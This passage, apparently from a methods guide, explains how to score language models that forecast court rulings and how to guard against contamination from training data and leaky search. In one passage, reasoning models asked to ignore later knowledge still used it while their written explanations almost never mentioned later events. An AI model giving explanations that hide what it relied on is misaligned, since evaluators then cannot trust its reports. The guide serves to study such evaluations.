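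The peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of the others'. If three models give 80%, 60% and 50% to the outcome that happens, they score +38, −5 and −33. The scores always sum to zero, so each one depends on who else took part. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) notes that a forecaster could create puppet accounts and have them make bad forecasts. A developer could similarly enter several weak models alongside its best one.

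Metaculus also averages over time, and it corrects for a problem that daily averaging causes when an early ruling can only mean "yes". Suppose the question is whether a court will reverse a judgment within ten months. There is a 50% chance that the court will reverse it at the end of the first month. Otherwise the court will not rule in time, and after the first month everyone will know this and forecast 0%.

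A forecaster who honestly says 50% in the first month gets an average Brier score of 0.25 if the court reverses. If it doesn't, nine months of perfect scores lower the average to 0.025, so the expected score is about 0.14. If the same forecaster says 91% instead, the expected score is 0.045. Exaggerating improves the expected score because the question closes early only when the answer is "yes".

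Metaculus prevents this by averaging scores up to the scheduled closing date and counting the days after an early resolution as 0, so a forecaster who was right can end up with a small score. Asking for forecasts at fixed stages and scoring each stage separately avoids the problem, because the date of the ruling then doesn't affect the weight of any answer.

### ForecastBench's rolling question sets

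ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects forecasts in rounds. In the original design, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), developers received 1,000 questions every two weeks and had 24 hours to submit answers, too little time to produce them by hand. Some questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Others came from data series, such as share prices, and asked for forecasts at eight dates from a week to ten years ahead.

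Developers could not avoid awkward questions by skipping them, because the benchmark filled in missing forecasts with 50% on data questions and the crowd's forecast on market questions. Using the crowd's forecast was generous, as Karger and colleagues admit some may argue, since a poor model could improve its score by skipping market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the benchmark now uses 50% for both.

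With rolling question sets, models tested a year apart answer different questions, which may not be equally hard. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe an adjustment for this in *How well can large language models predict the future?* It penalizes bad forecasts less on hard questions and rewards good forecasts less on easy ones. For market questions, they measure difficulty by the market's own Brier score.

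The published results use the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines it as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The index is not a proper score, though Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described it as one and corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, a forecaster would do best to answer 0% or 100%, but with hundreds of questions the incentive to misreport is tiny.

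Even an adjusted score can change after the forecasts are made. Dominus found that the published index for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although they had made their forecasts in July 2024. The index fell because the conversion adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen. An evaluator who compares models across Supreme Court terms can avoid this problem by publishing the plain difference between each model's Brier score and that of a fixed rule on the same cases.

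### A schedule for court cases

The simplest way to adapt these methods is to treat each Supreme Court term, or each month of appeals, as a round and ask for forecasts on every case at the same stages.

| Stage | When to ask | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Review granted | Within a week of the order | The petition, any response and the opinions below |
| Briefs filed | After the last brief and before the argument | The same, plus all the briefs |
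| Argument held | Within a day of the transcript's release | The same, plus the transcript |

For an ordinary appeal, the schedule uses the filing of the appeal instead of the grant of review. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used a different schedule for 322 prediction-market questions, asking each one at five dates between the market's opening and its resolution. That works for past questions, but an evaluator can't space dates this way for pending cases because the ruling date is unknown. The 1,610 forecasts also cover only 322 outcomes.

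A language model can give different answers to the same question, so each question should be asked more than once. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) asked each model every question five times in separate sessions, then scored the mean and the median of the five answers. The two scores barely differed. OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, scored 0.136 with the mean and 0.135 with the median.

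Averaging a model's forecasts before scoring them gives a different result from scoring each forecast and averaging the scores. If three runs give 60%, 70% and 80% and the event happens, the mean forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.090, while the three separate scores average 0.097. The mean forecast's score is never worse than the average of the separate scores. An evaluator should report both, because the average of the separate scores is what someone who asks the model only once can expect. Averaging the forecasts also pulls extreme answers towards the middle, so it can hide overconfidence in single answers.

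Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to make the runs agree, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the overall result noisier or biased.

The evaluator should also settle on the wording of the prompt before the first case. Lu tried a second prompt that asked for a fictional conversation between two famous forecasters, set after the event. With the same news articles, o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, a larger difference than the one between o3 and most of the other models on the ordinary prompt. An evaluator who tries several prompts and reports the best one will overstate what the model can do.

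Including a market price in the prompt can affect scores just as much. Dominus compared runs of ForecastBench's own models with and without the price and found a median improvement of about 16 points on the Brier Index with the price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied the prices, submitting the exact figure for 26 of 122 questions. A test of legal forecasting should leave the price out of the prompt.

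Some models will refuse to answer. In Lu's test, two DeepSeek models gave no forecast on nine questions about China and Taiwan. Researchers should decide before the test how to score refusals, for example by counting each as a forecast of 50%, and should report the number of refusals with the results.

Each answer needs a public timestamp from before the ruling. The evaluator can post a file with the model's exact version, the prompt, a list of the documents and the raw output of every run. If publishing the forecasts early would cause problems, the evaluator can instead post a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the forecasts, but changing even one of them later would produce a different hash.

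### The scoring formulas

For *N* yes-or-no questions, where *p*ᵢ is the forecast for case *i* and *o*ᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no,

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

With more than two possible outcomes, the forecaster gives each outcome *m* a probability *p*ᵢₘ, and *o*ᵢₘ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Σₘ (*p*ᵢₘ − *o*ᵢₘ)²

The forecast for *Chatrie* in the earlier section on writing questions gave 30% to affirming, 40% to reversing, 25% to vacating and 5% to anything else. The Court vacated, so the score is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.5625 + 0.0025, or 0.815. Giving each of the four outcomes 25% would have scored 0.75. For a yes-or-no question, the second formula gives twice the first, so two published Brier scores may not be comparable.

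The skill score measures improvement over a reference forecast, here the base rate:

skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score) / (base rate's Brier score)

A skill score of 0 means the model did no better than the base rate, and 1 is perfect. The base rate should come from earlier cases, since nobody could have known the test cases' win rate in advance.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. To separate them, the evaluator puts the forecasts into groups. Group *k* contains *n*ₖ cases with the same forecast *f*ₖ, of which a fraction ōₖ ended in "yes". The fraction across all cases is ō. Then

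Brier score = (1/*N*) Σₖ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σₖ *n*ₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term measures miscalibration, and lower is better. The second measures how much the outcomes differ between groups, and higher is better. Statisticians often call the second term "resolution", but Merkle and Hartman's name, "discrimination", is clearer because "resolution" here has nothing to do with resolving a question. The last term, uncertainty, depends on the cases and not on the forecaster.

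Suppose petitioners win exactly 66% of cases and a model answers 66% every time. The model is perfectly calibrated, so the first term is 0. All its forecasts are in one group, so the second term is also 0. Its Brier score therefore equals the uncertainty, 0.66 × 0.34, or 0.224. This is better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, even though it has not distinguished any case from another.

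Suppose another model gives petitioners a 90% chance of winning in half the cases and a 42% chance in the other half, and they win at exactly those rates. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.058 and its Brier score is 0.167. The two models would get the same score on a measure of calibration alone.

### Ten cases scored by hand

In this invented example, a model estimates the petitioner's chance of winning ten Supreme Court cases, with three runs for each case.

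| Case | Three runs | Mean | Petitioner won? | Brier score | Log score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88%, 90%, 92% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.11 | +85 |
| B | 85%, 92%, 93% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.11 | +85 |
| C | 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.11 | +85 |
| D | 87%, 90%, 93% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | −0.11 | +85 |
| E | 50%, 60%, 70% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | −0.51 | +26 |
| F | 55%, 60%, 65% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | −0.51 | +26 |
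| G | 45%, 65%, 70% | 60% | No | 0.36 | −0.92 | −32 |
| H | 15%, 20%, 25% | 20% | No | 0.04 | −0.22 | +68 |
| I | 10%, 20%, 30% | 20% | No | 0.04 | −0.22 | +68 |
| J | 15%, 15%, 30% | 20% | Yes | 0.64 | −1.61 | −132 |

The ten Brier scores add up to 1.44, so their mean is 0.144. For the split, the model's forecasts form three groups. Petitioners won all four cases forecast at 90%, two of the three at 60% and one of the three at 20%. They won seven of the ten cases overall, so the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

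- Miscalibration is (4 × 0.100² + 3 × 0.067² + 3 × 0.133²) / 10, or 0.011.
- Discrimination is (4 × 0.300² + 3 × 0.033² + 3 × 0.367²) / 10, or 0.077.
- The Brier score is 0.011 − 0.077 + 0.210, or 0.144, as before.

The next table compares the model with a rule that answers 66% for every case.

| Measure | Model | Always 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side of 50% | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Brier score | 0.144 | 0.212 |
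| Log score | −0.44 | −0.61 |
| Baseline score | +36 | +11 |
| Skill score against 66% | 0.32 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Discrimination | 0.077 | 0 |

These ten cases aren't enough to show that the model beats the rule, even though its Brier score looks much better (0.068 lower). The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one set of ten cases to another, is 0.081. Case J alone added 0.064 to the model's average score.

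### Why binned calibration error misleads in small samples

The most common calibration measure sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. It takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. In the ten-case example, the gaps are 10 percentage points for four cases, 6.7 for three and 13.3 for three, so the binned calibration error is 0.10.

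If the model were perfectly calibrated and made exactly these forecasts, its binned error would average 0.18, because the three or four outcomes in a bin can't match a forecast like 90% or 60%. The model's error of about 0.10 is lower than that by luck, and it doesn't show that the model's probabilities are off by ten points.

This bias shrinks slowly as cases are added. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of about 0.13 with 60 cases spread evenly over ten bins, and still about 0.04 with 600. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn of this bias and of the measure's sensitivity to the choice of bins. For example, if the petitioner had lost Case J, the error would have been 0.12 with the three groups. With a single bin it would have been 0, because the average forecast and the win rate would both have been 60%. The miscalibration term of the Brier score has the same small-sample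 bias.

In a small test, the evaluator can start without bins by comparing the average forecast with the share of cases that petitioners won. The model's forecasts average 60%, and petitioners won 70%. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the standard error of that gap would be 12.5 points, so a gap of 10 points is unremarkable. This check can miss errors that cancel out, with forecasts too high in some cases and too low in others. If the evaluator reports a binned error, they should also report the average binned error that a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same forecasts, which is easy to simulate.

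### How many cases are enough

Feldman analysed 56 signed Supreme Court decisions from the term that began in October 2025. Suppose a model predicts the winner in 42 of them, or 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 56), or 5.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 75% plus or minus about 11 points. This interval includes 66%, the expected accuracy of always choosing the petitioner.

This calculation assumes that the average follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) says this assumption usually makes error bars far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. With 56 cases and a result not too close to 0% or 100%, the assumption does little harm. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 62% to 84%. But for a model that got ten out of ten cases right, the simple formula gives error bars of zero width.

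To compare two models, the evaluator should give them the same cases and analyse the difference in score on each one. Miller calls this paired analysis. It removes much of the noise, because an unpredictable ruling hurts both models. The number of cases needed is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s* / *d*)²

where *d* is the true difference in Brier score and *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. If *d* is 0.02 and *s* is 0.15, the answer is about 440 cases. That is nearly eight Supreme Court terms, but only about a month's worth of argued federal appeals. One term of 56 cases could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.056.

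The evaluator should check the assumed value of *s* in a pilot test. Without pairing, the comparison takes many more cases. If the models answer different cases and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the evaluator needs about 1,570 cases per model. Testing calibration at a single probability also takes many cases. To detect with the same power that events forecast at 70% happen 60% of the time, an evaluator needs about 170 forecasts of 70%.

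A small test can also rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Lu cites an estimate that a forecaster whose probabilities contain substantial random noise would beat a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

The risk of mistaking chance for a real difference grows with the number of models. Comparing 12 models in pairs gives 66 comparisons, and even if all the models were equally good, about three of those comparisons would look significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pair tested, including pairs the evaluator might not have planned to report.

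### Nine votes are not nine tests

Feldman's 56 decisions include 495 individual votes, slightly fewer than nine per case because a justice occasionally sits out. Scoring votes instead of decisions gives an evaluator less than nine times as much evidence, because the justices in each case hear the same argument about the same law. A model that misunderstands the issue in a unanimous case will get all nine votes wrong for the same reason.

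The standard correction uses ρ, the correlation between errors on votes in the same case. If the average number of votes in a case is *m*, the effective sample size is

effective sample = total votes / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is 495 / 56, or about 8.8. The table gives the effective sample size for four possible correlations, and the margin of error for each if the model predicts 75% of the votes correctly.

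| Correlation within a case | Effective number of votes | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | ±3.8 points |
| 0.2 | 193 | ±6.1 points |
| 0.5 | 101 | ±8.5 points |
| 1 | 56 | ±11.3 points |

The evaluator can either estimate ρ from the model's own errors or use Miller's clustered standard error, which adds up how much the scores within each case vary together. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

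Running a model five times on 56 cases gives at most 56 independent results, not 280. More runs reduce the noise in the model's answers, but not the chance variation in which cases reached the Court that year.

Cases can also depend on each other. Two appeals that raise the same issue will often have the same result, so the evaluator should count them as one cluster. The same nine justices decide every case, so a model that misjudges one of them may repeat the error all term. Correcting for dependence within cases doesn't remove that problem. The evaluator needs rulings from other courts or later terms to learn whether the model's record carries over.

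### Cases still pending when the study ends

Some cases may still be undecided when the evaluator has to publish, and these slow cases differ from the rest. If a question's own deadline has passed, the evaluator can resolve it under the written rules and score it normally. For questions that are still open, the evaluator can calculate the best and worst possible results. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.20 on 50 decided cases and gave the petitioner a 70% chance of winning in each of ten pending ones. Its final average will be 0.18 if the petitioners win all ten and 0.25 if they lose all ten.

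Pending cases affect a comparison of two models less than they affect a single model's score. Suppose a rival gave 60% in the same ten pending cases. If the first model's average score on the 50 decided cases is better by more than 0.026, it will stay ahead however the ten are decided. The rival would need a lead of more than 0.014 to be sure of the same, though either lead could still be due to luck.

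ForecastBench gives provisional scores instead. Until a market question resolves, it uses the squared distance between the model's forecast and the crowd's latest one. This is useful for ranking models on the same questions, but the scores look far too good beside final ones. If the model says 70% and the market says 60%, the provisional score is 0.01. If 60% is the true probability, the expected final score is 0.25, because

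expected Brier score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

where *p* is the forecast and *q* the true probability. The provisional score leaves out the second part, which is 0.24 here. A recently tested model with many pending cases would therefore seem better than an older one whose cases have all ended. An evaluator who needs a provisional score can add *q*(1 − *q*) back, using the market price for *q*, and publish the result separately from the final scores.

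Crowd forecasts are a poor substitute for outcomes once the outcomes are known. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses a modified Brier score that compares a model's confidence with a number calculated from the crowd's last forecast, even though all its questions have resolved. That number can't exceed 0.73, so a model that was certain and right would score at least 0.07 instead of a perfect 0.

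Before the test begins, the evaluator should choose the date of the final scoring. If the forecasts for the pending cases are already public, anyone can complete the scores as the rulings arrive, even if the evaluator has moved on to newer models.

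## How a published ruling spoils the test, and how to guard against it

The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, the geofence warrant case, on 29 June 2026. Since then, a model asked to predict the ruling may answer correctly from memory or from a web page rather than by forecasting. Contamination occurs when the outcome of a case, or text written with knowledge of it, reaches the model before it answers. Retrospective tests run the greater risk because they use decided cases. But a prospective test can also be contaminated, for example if a draft opinion leaks.

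Contamination can hide poor calibration as well as raise scores. Suppose a model gives one side an 80% chance in each of 60 unfamiliar cases, and that side wins 39 of them, or 65%. The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Now add 40 cases whose rulings it has memorized, where it gives the winning side a 98% chance each time. Over all 100 cases, its average confidence is 87% and its accuracy is 79%, so it appears overconfident by only 8 points.

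### What a forecaster may fairly know

Material is fair if the public could read it on the forecast date and its author did not know the ruling. The table applies this rule to a forecast of *Chatrie* dated 1 June 2026.

| Material | Fair to use? |
|---|---|
| The Fourth Circuit's judgment and opinions | Yes |
| The briefs and the transcript of the April argument | Yes |
| A news report on which way the justices seemed to lean | Yes, but the model may copy it |
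| A prediction market's price on 1 June | Yes, but the model may copy it |
| The facts as the Supreme Court's opinion tells them | No, because the Court wrote them to explain its decision |
| The orders of 30 June vacating two other geofence rulings | No |
| The Fourth Circuit's October order scheduling a new argument | No, because it implies that the case came back |

The lower court's opinion is fair to include in the test, even though the court wrote it to justify a result, because that result is the one under appeal and every forecaster knows it. The evaluator needs a copy saved before the higher court rules, because legal databases often add a notice to an opinion when a higher court vacates it.

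Whether to let the model see market prices and commentary is a separate decision. Traders and reporters don't know the ruling, so neither source reveals it, but a model that repeats them shows only that it can find someone else's forecast. An evaluator should withhold both to test legal judgment, but can allow them to test how useful the model is with a web browser. Copying doesn't always help, since a model that followed the Associated Press's report on the *Chatrie* argument would probably have picked the losing side.

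### Rulings in the training data

Training data that runs to the autumn of 2026 probably includes news stories, law firm newsletters and blog posts about *Chatrie*. A model may have learned the result from these even if the data doesn't include the opinion.

There is little direct evidence on how many rulings models remember. *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court cases* (Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski, 2025) reports how well models sorted Supreme Court opinions by subject when given the text. The opinions came from a collection of 8,419, and the best model, a version of DeepSeek, chose the right one of 15 subjects 82% of the time. The models never had to say how a case had ended, so the results don't show whether they remember outcomes.

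Telling the model to ignore what it knows is the easiest remedy, and it only partly worked in a study by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They tested nine models on 477 questions from Metaculus, of which 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs and 276 after the latest. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but the models averaged 0.11 on the earlier set and 0.24 on the later one. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap.

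Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length made no reference to later events in 98.8% of the explanations they had to give for their forecasts. Yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models, 0.097 against 0.067.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, a retrospective test is much safer with appeals that no newspaper covered than with famous Supreme Court rulings.

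### Search results that contain the ruling

A model with unrestricted web access can look up the ruling in a decided case. Many researchers therefore limit the search to pages dated before the forecast, but search engines apply such limits badly.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched Google for pages from before each question opened, retrieving about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. These percentages are approximate because a language model rated the pages, and its ratings exactly matched those of human readers for 76% of a sample.

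The researchers found four ways in which later information gets through, and each could affect a court case:

- A website updates an old page. An encyclopedia article on *Chatrie* from 2025 may now begin with the ruling.
- An old article appears beside new links. A report on the April argument may have a headline about the June decision next to it.
- A page gives the wrong date for itself. A law firm may rewrite a client guide in July and leave "April" at the top.
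- A page omits something it would otherwise mention. If a full list of a term's reversals leaves out a case, a model can infer that the Court did not reverse.

Leakage was more common for older questions. About 46% of the pages contained later information when the date limit fell in 2021 or 2022, compared with about 27% for 2025. To measure how leakage affected forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages at all, and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most.

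Extra filtering reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. In an audit for *OracleProto* (2026), a system for testing forecasts on past events, 137 of 10,000 search results (1.37%) still contained later facts after filtering. If leaks occur at random, a model that reads 50 results has about an even chance of seeing at least one.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) tested date-limited search on court cases in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They asked the model Qwen3.5-35B to forecast whether the petitioner would win in each of 100 Supreme Court cases, as of a date between argument and decision. They split the model's stated reasons into separate claims, estimated how much each one moved the forecast, and calculated what share of that influence came from claims that became public only after that date. Date-limited search raised the share from 11.7% to 32.5%. The Brier score improved only from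 0.185 to 0.165, a difference that could easily be luck with 100 cases.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaks matter little in law, because precedents and earlier filings already contain most of what a forecaster needs. But the model may also have remembered many of the rulings, which would have left search little to add. Their measure can't rule this out, because it covers only the reasons the model wrote down. They would have needed a second group of Supreme Court cases, decided after the model's training cutoff, to separate the two explanations.

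It is safest to give the model no web access. At each stage of the case, the evaluator saves the briefs, the lower-court opinions and the transcript, and gives the model only those files. If the test requires wider reading, the model can search a copy of the web saved before the ruling.

### Facts written by the body that decided the case

Courts and agencies usually write down the facts of a case after deciding which evidence to believe. A statement that may sound neutral, such as "the claimant failed to report the injury", can be the reason the claimant lost.

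In *Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, Manathunga and Doan (2026) tested eight models on disputes before the North Carolina Industrial Commission, which decides claims over workplace injuries. They gave the models only the issues for the hearing in 6,103 cases, and the findings of fact from the decision in 14,225. Average accuracy was 51% with the issues and 84% with the findings.

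Part of that 33-point gap has causes other than leakage. The models didn't account for how often workers win these disputes, and did worse on the issues data than always choosing the worker, which would have been right about 63% of the time. The findings also contain medical evidence that both sides knew before the hearing. Manathunga and Doan attribute the improvement to this richer text and assume that the findings "also exist beforehand". But the findings include the commission's judgment about which doctor to believe, which doesn't exist before the hearing. An evaluator could measure that judgment's effect by giving a model the medical records and testimony for the same cases instead of the findings.

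In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that reveal outcomes. They used 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal judgments and trained simple statistical models to predict whether each claim would win, lose or end some other way. The input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model told to leave out the result had written from the judgment. Human readers still found signs of the outcome in 26% of the test claims.

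The researchers then had a language model pick out 200 telling phrases, such as "claimant failed to", from the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best model used. The table shows the effect on the score, which averages performance over the three outcomes and runs from 0 to 100.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Model using all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases hidden during the test | 60.9 |
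| Model trained again without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Model trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.1 |
| Law PhD students with the same summaries | About 51 |

Predictions from the 200 phrases alone beat the students', yet removing them lowered the full model's score by less than two points. Watson and colleagues are too generous in taking this as a sign that judgments remain usable for prediction after cleaning. A judge who has decided for the employer can leave out facts that helped the worker, and deleting phrases won't restore them. The list of phrases is also rough. The language model's labels matched a law professor's on only 53% of a sample of 30. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual name for a claim over unpaid wages, which both parties know from the start.

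Inputs like these help explain why so few of the papers in Medvedeva and McBride's 2023 review made real forecasts. Researchers still use them. In one task in the *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), a model receives the "Court Findings" section of a judgment and has to name the kinds of compensation involved. According to Watson and colleagues, Medvedeva's group got worse results on European Court of Human Rights cases when it switched to documents from before the judgment. Missing information may also explain some of that drop, since the early documents don't contain everything the court later considered.

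### Decision dates, sister cases and leaked drafts

A ruling's date can be a clue to its content. The Supreme Court tends to release its most divisive decisions in late June, and *Chatrie* came out on 29 June with a 6–3 vote. A model that knows this date can guess that the justices disagreed, which helps it forecast the vote split more than the winner. An evaluator can reveal the date by accident, for example by setting each retrospective question's deadline a few days after the ruling. Every case should have the same deadline, such as the end of the term. Stiglitz's test, described in a later section, excludes decision dates. In a prospective test, it is fair for the model to know that a case is still undecided on the day of the forecast.

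A ruling in a sister case (one that raises the same issue) can reveal almost as much as the ruling being forecast. Anyone who had read *Chatrie* on 29 June could have predicted that the Court would vacate the two other geofence rulings the next day. A forecaster may fairly use related rulings that are already public when the forecast is made. For example, the California judgment for Anthropic in August 2026 came out a month before the District of Columbia Circuit ruled on the same company's petitions, so forecasts made during that month could properly use it. An evaluator who trains a model on some cases and tests it on others should also keep sister cases in the same set.

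Draft opinions seldom leak, but a leak can greatly weaken the test. On 2 May 2022, Politico published a draft of the Supreme Court's opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the case that ended the constitutional right to abortion. The Court issued its decision on 24 June. Justices can change their votes, so the outcome was still uncertain in late May, but a forecast made then mostly tested whether the forecaster had read the news. After a leak, the evaluator should keep the forecasts made before it and exclude later ones or report them separately.

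### An audit of cancer trial forecasts

The most detailed audit of leakage and recall comes from medicine. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four language models whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion or stop early. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability of completion to a randomly chosen completed trial than to a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

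One input, the public registry's enrolment field, contained the outcome. For a stopped trial, it gives the number of patients who had joined before the trial stopped, although it looks like part of the trial's design. The ratio of this number to the planned one had an AUC of 0.755 by itself, while the planned number alone did no better than guessing.

The models also recognised the trials. From the design details alone, without the title or enrolment, they gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of them. With only the number and title, their AUC was within 0.016 of their AUC with the full record minus enrolment.

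Fezzi then collected 136 trials whose final status appeared in the registry after GPT-5.5's cutoff of 1 December 2025. GPT-5.5's AUC was 0.65 on these trials, down from 0.84 on the main set. Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 0.90 to 0.72, even though 93 of the 136 outcomes came before its own later cutoff. If memory explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should have been largest on those 93 trials. It was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on the other 43, whose outcomes neither model could have seen. Only 9 of the 43 stopped early, so the 0.24 figure is uncertain, but the results don't suggest that Claude's advantage came from remembered outcomes.

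Three lessons carry over to court cases:

- Check every field against its history. A docket sheet downloaded today may show the date a case ended or a long run of late entries. The evaluator should rebuild it as it stood on the forecast date.
- Sort cases by the date of the ruling. Fezzi found that splitting trials by when their results were posted failed to separate seen from unseen outcomes, because nearly all the trials had finished before the models' cutoffs. The date on which a database added a case would mislead in the same way.
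- Use models with different cutoffs as a check on each other, as Fezzi did with Claude and GPT-5.5.

The drop may be a different size for court cases. The later clinical trials differed from the earlier ones in ways that could make them harder to predict, and news of a stopped trial can spread long before the registry changes. Most court rulings become public on one known day, which should make a comparison of court cases cleaner.

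### Checks, and what defeats them

An evaluator who has to use decided cases can check for contamination in several ways, but none of them can prove that a test is free of it.

| Check | Sign of contamination | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores before and after the cutoff | Scores are worse on later rulings | The later cases may be harder, or the stated cutoff wrong |
| Ask the model for the ruling | It gives the right disposition and vote | It may guess, or know the result and not give it |
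| Mask the names | Scores fall | The facts may identify the case, and names can carry useful information |
| Alter an important fact | The forecast still matches the real ruling | No court has decided the altered case |
| Read the search logs | A page contains later text | Logs can't reveal what the model remembers |

Comparing scores before and after the cutoff requires many cases and accurate cutoff dates. If individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the evaluator needs about 250 cases on each side to reliably detect a difference of 0.05, which is more than four Supreme Court terms per side. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions and found no sharp drop in performance after the cutoff. The four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on the earlier questions and between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later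 ones (lower is better). But the "post-cutoff" group began on 30 June 2025, before the cutoffs the researchers list for three of those four models. The fourth, Opus 4.1, did not get worse either. Memory may help little with obscure market questions, or the later questions may have been easier.

A better version gives the same cases to two models with different training cutoffs. Li and colleagues did this with questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ended around December, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions too recent for either model's training data, so DeepSeek's advantage on the earlier questions probably came from having the answers in its training data.

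Direct questions about recall should ask for something hard to guess, such as a docket number. In Fezzi's test, the models claimed to recognise between 89% and 99% of the trials but could identify far fewer. Models can also invent a case history. In an example from *TEMPO* (2026), a model with a cutoff of 4 June 2018 had to forecast *Luther v. Berryhill*, a dispute over disability benefits. Its evidence included two later rulings against Luther, but the recorded outcome was a win for her. An evaluator can estimate how often this happens by asking about pending cases, where any ruling the model claims to remember must be invented.

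A model can remember how a dispute ended without remembering the case number, so its failure to identify a case is weak evidence that it doesn't remember the ruling. Manathunga and Doan removed names and dates from a sample of their cases and asked two models for the case number, the year and the parties. The models couldn't supply them, and the researchers concluded that memory was not an important factor for any of the eight models in their study. That is plausible for obscure injury claims, but they didn't test the other six models this way.

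Masking works poorly for famous cases. A description of a credit union robbery, a warrant to Google and a 150-metre circle identifies *Chatrie* without any names. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which a language model replaces the case names and citations with plausible invented ones but keeps the facts. This also removes legitimate information, such as which court decided a precedent, which a lawyer needs to know.

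Altering the facts avoids some of these problems. An evaluator could rewrite *Chatrie* so that the police already suspected Chatrie and had a warrant for his records alone. His chance of winning should then fall sharply. If the model still gives him a 90% chance, it may be repeating the real result, or it may have misread the new facts. This check can cast doubt on a forecast but can't score it.

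### How a ruling retires a question

The next table compares the timeline of *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the tariff case, with the cutoffs of four models. The cutoffs come from Fezzi, except for Opus 4.1's, which Li, Li and Cong estimated.

| Date | The case | The models |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pending | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.1, with training data to about March |
| 5 November 2025 | The Supreme Court hears argument | |
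| 1 December 2025 | Awaiting a ruling | GPT-5.5's training data ends |
| February 2026 | The Court rules against the tariffs | |
| March 2026 | Decided | Gemini 3.6 Flash's training data ends |
| April 2026 | Decided | Date of the GPT-5.5 version that Fezzi tested |
| June 2026 | Decided | Claude Opus 5.5's training data ends |

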